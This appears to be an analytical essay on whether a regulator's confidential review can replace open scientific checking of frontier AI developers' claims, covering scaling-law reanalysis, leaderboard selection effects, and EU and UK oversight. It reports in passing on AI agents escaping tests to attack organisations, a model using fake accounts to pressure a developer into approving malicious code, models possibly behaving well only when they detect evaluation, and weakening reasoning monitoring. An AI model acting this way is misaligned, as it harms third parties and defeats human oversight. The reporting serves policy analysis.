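Only the commercial arguments apply to a parameter count. A developer seeking to keep it secret would have to explain how a rival could use it, and xAI's experience suggests that general statements would not be enough. A range would reveal less than the exact number. The EU's Model Documentation Form already gives downstream providers a range, and some of them may compete with the developer, so there seems to be little reason to withhold the same range from the public.

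The biological test is a harder case because publishing its questions could do harm in two ways. Hazardous questions might teach an attacker something, and even harmless ones could end up in later models' training data and make those models' scores less reliable. This contamination is not misuse, but it is a good reason to withhold questions that are still in use. The developer can still publish the score, the number of questions, how it marked the answers and a few harmless examples.

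The risk of misuse and the need for candour are both reasons to report a flaw promptly and in confidence, but neither justifies keeping it secret permanently. Once the developer has repaired the flaw, the developer or the authority could publish what went wrong without naming whoever reported it.

### Leaks and theft

All four arguments depend on the authority's ability to keep the material secret. An official could leak a file. A hacker could also steal one, and the penalties for officials who disclose secrets do not prevent that. An authority that collects material from every major developer is a more attractive target than any single developer.

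The aviation record is encouraging. The FAA wrote in 2021 that the reporting system's confidentiality had not been breached under NASA's management. But those files are easier to protect because NASA removes the identities, while technical files on a frontier model would not be useful without their sensitive content. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the risk. According to Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, AI agents compromised parts of the company's production systems. The attack shows what attackers can now do, but since Hugging Face is not a regulator, it doesn't show how well a government office would resist them.

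An authority can reduce the danger of holding confidential details by keeping fewer of them. Officials could inspect a hazardous test at the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy, and could delete the details of a flaw once they have confirmed the repair. But they would then have less material to consult if a question came up later.

Leaks are most serious when they expose the details with the strongest reasons for confidentiality, such as unrepaired flaws, which an attacker could use the same day. Leaked parameter counts wouldn't endanger anyone, though they would embarrass the regulator and might interest a few competitors.

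## What open scientific checking does and what it needs

When a developer keeps details of a model confidential, outsiders cannot find mistakes in them. Open checking is the scrutiny of a claim by anyone who chooses to examine it, using published information, with the results published too. It has five parts:

- Repetition means running a study again to see whether the result comes out the same.
- Reanalysis means redoing the calculation on the original data, perhaps with a better method.
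- Unappointed criticism comes from people who look for faults without needing an invitation, a contract or the author's consent.
- Building on a result means using it in further work. This can expose errors, because work that relies on a false result tends to fail.
- A public record keeps the claim, the criticisms and the replies available, so that later readers can see who was right.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the ideals behind these practices in a 1942 essay on science and democracy. One is shared knowledge, which he called "communism": findings belong to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only the credit. This norm supports reanalysis and building on results, since both need material from the original researcher. Another is organised scepticism, which requires scientists to suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence, whoever vouches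 for it, and so supports repetition and criticism. The public record needs both norms because it has to preserve doubts as well as findings.

Merton described standards that scientists expected one another to meet, though many did not. He wrote mainly about findings. The expectation that researchers should also share their raw data and code came later, and in AI the data and code matter more than almost anything else they could share.

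### Peer review, audits and compliance checks

In peer review, a journal or conference picks a few experts to read a paper before publication. They usually judge whether the work looks sound without repeating it. Open checking mostly starts after publication and has no end date.

An auditor examines a company's evidence against agreed criteria, usually under a contract that limits what they can publish. Auditors may see far more than the public does, but nobody else can check their work without the same access. In a compliance check, an authority examines whether a company has met its legal duties. A developer could meet a duty to describe its safety tests accurately even if the tests were poor evidence that the model was safe.

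### The information each part needs

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 80% of the 500 questions in a test correctly, and that a rival's model answered 78%. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the questions, the prompts, the settings, the marking rules and access to the same versions of both models.

A reanalysis would need much less, but the two percentages would not be enough. The table gives two sets of answers that produce the same scores.

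| | Both models right | Only the developer's model right | Only the rival's model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 370 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Set B | 388 | 12 | 2 | 98 |

The comparison depends on the questions that only one model got right. In set A these split 30 to 20, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. In set B they split 12 to 2, and equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 80. The developer's lead is therefore weak evidence that its model is better in set A and fairly strong evidence in set B. A reader could tell these cases apart in a few minutes, but only with the result for each question, not just the percentages.

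The other parts of open checking have their own requirements, and developers have failed to meet all of them at one time or another.

| Part | What it needs | A case where outsiders lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The test material, the method and access to the same model | OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own private code |
| Reanalysis | The result for each question or training run | A developer that publishes only an average score |
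| Unappointed criticism | A clear account of the method, and freedom to publish | None of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests |
| Building on a result | Enough detail to reuse the method | OpenAI gave compute in its GPT-4 chart only as a fraction of GPT-4's own |
| Public record | Dated claims about an identifiable version of a model | Google did not publish enough to show which model its updated Deep Think mode ran on |

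Open scientific checking does not require a developer to publish everything. An outsider can reanalyse test scores without knowing the parameter count, and can criticise a safety argument without access to the weights.

### Chinchilla and the recovered data

A reanalysis of work by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows how much outsiders can do with very little. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more training data. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. They then applied this principle to train a model called Chinchilla, using about 20 tokens of training data per parameter.

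The team reached its conclusion by three methods. In one of them, it fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated. Other researchers used the published values for theory and planning.

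DeepMind published a chart of the individual training runs' results but did not release them as a table. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI converted the chart into a format that lists the position and colour of every dot. They read each model's size and training compute from the dot's position, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the colour. They recovered 245 runs this way and fitted the formula again.

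Their constants differed from DeepMind's, and they found three problems:

- DeepMind's formula fitted the recovered data poorly. Much of the mismatch came from rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28, but a more precise value of 0.2849 survived in comments in the paper's source file. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone inflated the data term, B/D^β, by about 13%.
- The stated uncertainty was far too small. DeepMind put the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 runs to be so precise.
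- The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio it had used for Chinchilla.

That last error could have been expensive. With the 2.4 × 10^25 operations from the earlier example, a developer using 20 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 450 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens. At 70 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 240 billion parameters and need 17 trillion tokens, almost twice as much data.

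After the reanalysis appeared, one of DeepMind's lead authors explained on Twitter that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before finding the best values. The corrected fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The reanalysis strengthened the paper's main conclusion while correcting one of its calculations. It also showed that the advice was uncertain at larger scales, since the recovered data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

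Other researchers have since checked these findings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under various changes and found its guidance robust. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), researchers automatically read 115 points from a different chart in the DeepMind paper, a chart they describe as the only public record of those runs. They too found that the interval should have been more than 40 times as wide and that the main conclusion stood.

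The case also shows how fragile open checking can be. DeepMind's paper had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and the mistake went uncorrected for about two years. Besiroglu and colleagues could recover the data only because DeepMind had saved the chart in a suitable format, and they got the precise value of β from comments that weren't intended for readers. With a table of the 400 results, they could have done the same work in an afternoon.

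### Scores that nobody reported

A check of published data can miss problems in the data that were left out. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, and the industry and the press have given its rankings great weight.

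In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million head-to-head comparisons involving 243 models on Chatbot Arena. They found that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

This practice raises a company's score even if no version is better than the others, because luck affects every score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions may have differed in quality, so some of the best version's advantage could have been real, but a reader who saw only one score could not tell how much was due to luck.

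The ranking on such a leaderboard could mislead even if every score were calculated correctly. To detect this, an outsider needs to know how many tests a company ran and what happened to the results it didn't publish. Outsiders need the same information about a developer that runs a safety test several times and reports one result.

Singh and colleagues found other advantages for large companies. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the site had quietly retired 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently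 and limit how many versions a company could test at once.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed them to users too rarely. An auditor with that interest would normally have to step aside. In open checking, the interest gives others a reason to examine the work closely, but it can also be useful, because a competitor has the motive and the knowledge to find a fault. Merton argued that scientists' honesty depends less on personal virtue than on others' ability to test their claims. Others could test this paper only in part, because although most of the battles came from public datasets, some of the data belonged to Cohere or came to it privately from the site.

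### Two weeks of argument about pretraining loss

The best recent example of open checking at the frontier began on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) voluntarily published the loss of OpenAI's base models, the versions that come straight out of pre-training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits to the pace of AI development. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent. OpenAI had cited the same concern about competitors in 2023 to justify withholding details of GPT-4.

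Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained the measure the same day. The tester gives a model the words "I really like", and looks up the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next, such as "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text gives the loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token and n is the number of tokens. Raschka praised OpenAI's openness but wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute, which OpenAI had not published.

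Two days later METR, the independent evaluator, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose from about 2% to about 14%. METR gives a range of four to ten times for different ways of fitting the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

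Critics quickly questioned the data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gathers several objections, including the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. OpenAI had tested its models on a small amount of its own code. It had also changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and readers could not tell whether it had corrected for this. If a new tokeniser divides a passage into 200 tokens instead of 250, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have a 25% higher loss per token. An uncorrected change in that direction would make OpenAI's early progress look slower than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration.

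Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code might make them look better than they are. Outsiders could check this on open-weight models. Ivanov did so on 30 November in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measuring the loss of 19 such models on code, web text and other material. The choice of material made little difference to the results. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the same comparison on OpenAI's models.

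Ivanov also tested Pachocki's proposal. The best open-weight reasoning models had been gaining 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast, because of improvements outside pre-training. If this result holds for the most advanced closed models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would, but published the code so that others could repeat the analysis.

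Anthropic joined in on 4 December, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented a loss curve for the company's models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. According to Techkoll, he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning after pre-training had greatly raised scores on the Epoch index while hardly changing loss.

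METR then updated its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The next day, three METR researchers addressed why neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capabilities index showed a matching acceleration. They hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which would let test scores improve even while loss hardly changed.

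Within two weeks the exchange had produced a calculation, several objections, a test of one of them, similar figures from a competitor and a new hypothesis, all in public and without any authority asking for it. But the two companies used different test data, so their curves cannot be compared directly. Outsiders do not have either company's data or base models, so they could reanalyse and criticise the measurements but not repeat them. Anyone who accepts the acceleration is therefore trusting that OpenAI measured its models correctly, although the competitor's similar trend makes a simple error less likely.

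### The weakness of open checking in machine learning

A sceptic could reply that these cases are unusual, and that secrecy does little harm to science if open checking rarely happens. Researchers seldom repeat machine-learning studies, and hardly anyone outside the largest companies has enough compute to train a frontier model again.

Much of this is true for repetition. Besiroglu and colleagues did not retrain DeepMind's 400 models. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, because it did not fit on the available machine. Other developers are best placed to repeat large studies, and they do so for their own purposes. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Google and by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which also found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. DeepSeek added that the best ratio depends on the quality of the data. DeepSeek's result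 is more independent than Google's, because Google owns DeepMind. Outsiders know about DeepSeek's result only because DeepSeek published it.

Reanalysis is much cheaper, and there is good evidence from the past few months that people do it when they can get the data. METR publishes results for its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model fails half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models. Their method predicted the models' successes on held-out data better than METR's did. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold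 increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

METR had treated the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often came from a few people or from an expert's estimate. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test this.

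AI wrote practically all of the code for that reanalysis. As models do more of this work, results that go unchecked are increasingly likely to be unchecked for lack of published data rather than lack of skilled labour.

Publication still does not guarantee that anyone will look. ErnestScribbler's and Ivanov's posts both appeared on the discussion site LessWrong at the end of November, and neither had attracted a comment there by early December. Critics can also be wrong, and a faulty reanalysis that nobody reads may go uncorrected for as long as DeepMind's faulty fit did. Open checking therefore does not reliably ensure that any particular claim is right. It is better at finding errors in claims that enough people care about, such as those about the speed of AI progress.

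Withholding the data limits even this checking. METR also produced a graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, but could share almost none of the figures behind it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses an AI model to redraw the graph with different trend lines and finds it compatible with more than one account of Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) uses public scores instead and proposes that Anthropic simply got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The usual explanation is that coding agents are now speeding up Anthropic's research. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for forecasts, because a one-off boost may not happen again. The unpublished scores of the internal models are some of the best evidence for deciding between them.

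## Whether a regulator's check can replace open checking

Officials can demand the kind of unpublished scores that outside analysts lack. That makes a compromise look attractive, in which developers keep their details confidential and an authority checks them on everyone's behalf. The claim that such a check can do the work of open checking is the substitution argument. It has five premises and a conclusion:

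1. The authority gets the information it needs to check a developer's claims.
2. It has the staff, skill and computing power to use the information.
3. It is independent, and willing to act on what it finds.
4. It looks for the faults that scientists would look for.
5. Its findings reach the people who rely on the model, and those people have good reason to believe them.
6. Therefore, the public loses little if only the authority sees the details.

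The argument needs all five premises. Even excellent scientists can't check a record they never receive, and a correct finding doesn't help a company choose a model if it is never published. Open checking has gaps too, so it is fairer to compare a regulator's check with what outsiders would catch given the same information than with a perfect check.

### Getting the information

A regulator with legal powers has large advantages over the public. The European Commission can compel answers, test a model with the same depth of access as the developer's own staff, and fine a company for a misleading reply. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An outsider has no remedy if a company refuses a request for data.

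The Commission has started to use these advantages. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. A company has little reason to publish a full count of its incidents, and publishing full details of its safety changes might help an attacker.

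It is less clear that the law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, one possible answer is that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

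Authorities without legal powers depend on developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models before release if their developers agree. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute access first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organisations got access. In July the institute had reported that the earlier Mythos 5 used fake identities in a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not explain the exclusion or link it to that finding, according to *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

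A likely explanation emerged later in the month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The two companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

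The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to an 11 October newspaper report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even if the institute received Mythos 5.1 that day, that was nearly six weeks after the release, too late to influence the safeguards Anthropic released it with. Outsiders don't know whether the British testers would have found anything the Americans missed, but the British lost access for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work.

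In September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a requirement would mean regulators no longer need companies' consent, but a foreign regulator would still depend on the developer's home government. In June, for example, the US temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

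### Checking what companies declare

A regulator can also receive all the information it asked for without knowing whether it is true. In an open letter of November 2026, three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to enforce the frontier AI rules in full. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results.

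Training compute is a good example of the problem. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model took 2.4 × 10^25 operations over 75 days, told the AI Office that it took only 0.9 × 10^25. That is below the EU's threshold, so the Act would no longer presume that the model poses systemic risk. An official could compare the claim with other entries in the Model Documentation Form, such as the size of the model, the amount of data and the total working time of the chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second on average, the number of chips is:

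chips = operations / (seconds of training × operations per chip per second)

The true figure requires about 9,300 chips and the false one about 3,500. If the developer had entered the working time of 9,300 chips, the official would see that something was wrong. But the developer supplies all the numbers, so it could falsify one and adjust the others to match. In that case, the official would need evidence from elsewhere, such as electricity bills, a cloud company's records or a whistleblower.

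Publishing a false figure would put it in front of more people who might recognise it as implausible, including rivals' engineers and the developer's former staff, but would not by itself expose it. Once someone suspects a lie, a regulator has better tools than the public for proving it.

### Staff, skill and computing power

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice expected its safety rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies. If the whole safety team worked only on these companies, each would get between 2.5 and 7.6 people.

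The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that with so few people on enforcement, the office should focus on the companies with the most capable models. That is sensible advice, but it would leave outsiders to do most of the checking of other developers' claims.

The office also struggled to fill its senior scientific posts. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse got the job in December 2025, when it still had no lead scientific adviser (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The advertisement for the adviser's post emphasized testing and evaluating models (Euronews, 2025). In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued against appointing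 an existing official. They wrote that the adviser would influence hiring, and that the office would have trouble attracting scientists without a well-qualified one.

The post eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as enforcement began. Abate works on verifying and controlling stochastic systems, whose behaviour depends partly on chance, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The appointment answers Petropoulos and Reddel's main objection, but it came too late to influence the first version of the Code of Practice.

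Much of the AI Office's expertise comes from temporary outside advisers. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 people with experience in fields such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing to its Scientific Panel for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their main tasks are to alert the AI Office to systemic risks and to advise it on classifying and evaluating models. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of several members from the University of Cambridge.

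Sixty such experts are probably better qualified than most volunteers who would read a published report. But the panel resembles peer review more than open checking, because the Commission chose the members and confidentiality limits what they can tell colleagues. An outside scientist with the relevant knowledge cannot join in without being appointed. Epoch AI's researchers needed no appointment to discover that DeepMind had understated the uncertainty in its Chinchilla paper.

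Computing power may be a smaller obstacle than staff. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and the Commission can request access to the machines that run the model. Neither officials nor most outsiders could repeat a frontier training run.

Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan, but the institute has had to rely on voluntary access. The AI Office can demand access to a model but is short of staff. Neither clearly satisfies both of the first two premises.

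### Political pressure

A regulator that knows about a fault may still hesitate to act. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Many of the leading AI developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar response.

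The Commission also wants Washington's cooperation. It has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises. And it promotes the industry it supervises, with Abate's job covering both the AI Office's work on innovation and its scientific assessment of models.

These are reasons for concern, but they aren't evidence that officials have been lenient with anyone. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and may open them in December or January. By then, five or six months will have passed since OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which is a long time in AI. The Commission will have had its enforcement powers for all but the first days of that period.

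Outside critics have interests of their own, as Cohere did when its researchers examined Chatbot Arena, and some depend on AI companies for access or work. But a government that wants to suppress a finding can pressure one regulator far more easily than every outside critic.

### Judgement calls that look like measurements

Even an independent, well-staffed regulator might miss a fault that its rules do not require it to look for. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers make many value judgements in their safety work, such as when to stop testing, and that these are treated as technical facts. The Code of Practice asks companies to justify some of their criteria but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Officials who accept a company's framing will not notice the value judgements they could question.

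Her main example is the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which made tests of its dangerous capabilities hard to interpret. A model that refuses a task may or may not be able to do it. In her account, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable but unwilling.

A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model is given 100 dangerous tasks and completes 50, fails 20 and refuses 30. A later version completes 40, fails 15 and refuses 45.

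| How the tester treats refusals | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 80% | 85% |
| As failures | 50% | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 71% | 73% |

The same results make the later version seem more dangerous under OpenAI's rule and less dangerous if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible and that OpenAI partly disclosed it. She objects that OpenAI did not mark it as a judgement in the system card and is not required to.

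An official who had the result for each task could recalculate the score in minutes, and so could any reader if OpenAI published those results. But the official's main job is to check whether the company met its duties, and an accurate description of the scoring rule may be enough for that. A rival or an academic who disliked the rule would have a reason to recalculate the score with a different one.

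She takes a second example from the same card. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Better measurement could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but neither measurement nor publication could settle how much deterioration is acceptable, though publication would let more people argue about it.

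The Commission has done better here than readers might expect from the argument. According to Uuk, its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Officials can therefore pursue a scientific concern, at least once others have raised it.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements. Each company would say what it decided at each point and on what principle, but would remain free to make its own decisions. The office could then compare companies and ask outliers for their reasons. This would help with choices that someone has already identified, like the treatment of refusals, but less with faults nobody has thought of. Companies might also answer with the kind of tidy, after-the-fact explanation that Orr criticised in accounts of training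 data.

The limit on what officials may request protects companies from speculative requests, but it also makes officials less likely to find unexpected faults. They cannot collect a company's results merely because something interesting might turn up. DeepMind's faulty curve fit, for example, broke no rule that a regulator would have been enforcing.

### What reaches the people who use a model

The British work on Mythos 5 shows what a state tester can add to public knowledge when it publishes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during the institute's evaluation, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. An ordinary reader of system cards could not have discovered this. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested.

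They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell when someone was evaluating them. The difference matters a great deal to a company that wants to use one. Better training might also improve a model's behaviour at work, but a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could be as aggressive as before once it is in use.

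Readers know about the dispute because the tester and the developer both published their views. If the institute had reported only to ministers, the public might have heard just the developer's explanation. To judge who is right, outside researchers would need transcripts of the tests, or enough access to run variations that look less like tests.

Users have learned much less from the EU's inquiry so far. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it was assessing the two companies' replies, but the replies are not public. Users may eventually get a warning or a decision, but they have neither yet.

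How reassuring silence is depends on facts that users don't have. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of models have a serious flaw and that an authority finds 60% of such flaws, raises no false alarms and always publishes a warning. If there is no warning, the probability that a model is flawed falls from 30% to about 15%:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

If the authority publishes only half of what it finds, its silence lowers the probability from 30% to about 23%. If it never examined the model, the probability stays at 30%. A user who cannot tell these situations apart has little reason to trust a model just because no regulator has objected.

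A regulator could name the models it examined, describe the tests it ran and say which claims it could not verify, without publishing trade secrets. Users would still have to take the findings on trust, but they would know what the regulator had looked at.

### The chance of finding a flaw

A simple calculation, using assumed figures, shows when many weak checkers can outperform one strong one. A regulator with confidential access has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw. This is roughly the chance it would have if it were 85% likely to receive the relevant information, 85% likely to be able to use it, and 85% likely to look for that kind of flaw (0.85³ ≈ 0.61).

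Now suppose the developer publishes the information and 200 independent outside groups examine it. Each has only a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

With thin information, such as a short summary, each group's chance might fall to 0.2%:

1 − 0.998^200 ≈ 0.33

The outsiders easily beat the regulator in one case and clearly lose in the other. It would take 46 groups to beat the regulator's 0.6 if each had a 2% chance of success, and 458 if each had a 0.2% chance.

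The assumption that the groups are independent is weak, because researchers read the same papers, use the same software and tend to worry about the same things. Suppose that 30% of flaws are ones that none of the 200 groups would think to look for, and that each group still has a 2% chance of finding any other flaw. The outsiders' chance of finding a given flaw then falls to 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69, and even a million groups could not raise it above 0.70. If they all overlooked 40% of flaws, they would do slightly worse than the regulator.

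Copying has a similar effect. If the 200 groups used only 20 different methods, and all the groups using the same method found or missed the flaw together, the chance of finding it with full information would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33. That is no better than the chance with thin information and 200 independent groups.

The lack of response to Ivanov's test of pretraining loss suggests that the assumption of 200 groups is also too high for most claims. The number of capable readers might range from hundreds for a prominent claim about a famous model to none for an obscure entry in a smaller company's documentation.

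More checkers also produce more false alarms. If each of the 200 groups had a 1% chance of reporting a flaw that did not exist, the chance of at least one false report would be about 87%. Other researchers can sort good criticism from bad if the evidence is public, but that takes time. An authority that could inspect the model might settle some of these disputes faster.

### Replacing open checking and adding to it

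A government can use both the regulator and outsiders, although the calculation so far treats them as alternatives. Outsiders still read system cards under regulator-only disclosure, and a regulator can keep its powers if a developer publishes more. The table combines the two checks, assuming that the regulator's chance of finding a flaw does not depend on whether outsiders find it.

| Information available to outsiders | Outsiders alone | Outsiders and the regulator |
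|---|---|---|
| Thin, 200 independent groups | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Thin, with a shared blind spot for 30% of flaws | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Full, 200 independent groups | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Full, with a shared blind spot for 30% of flaws | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Adding a regulator helps most when the public has little information, as is now the case for training data and methods. In the first row, it more than doubles the chance of finding a flaw. This is a strong argument for giving authorities confidential access, but it doesn't show that they can replace open checking. Even with a regulator in place, fuller publication raises the chance from 0.73 to 0.99, or from 0.69 to 0.88 if outsiders share a blind spot.

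A regulator's check adds more when its blind spots differ from everyone else's. A regulator that relied on the developer's own tests, or hired only people with the same training as the outside critics, would miss many of the same flaws and add less than the table suggests. One that checks chip records, questions staff or tests a model without its safeguards could find things that outsiders could not, however many of them were looking.

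Open checking was never a safe option for unrepaired flaws and hazardous test questions, so a regulator's check does not replace any open checking there. The argument that a regulator can replace open checking is much weaker for scoring rules, the number of test runs and the results for harmless questions. Many people could check these with little effort, and publishing them would usually cause little harm.

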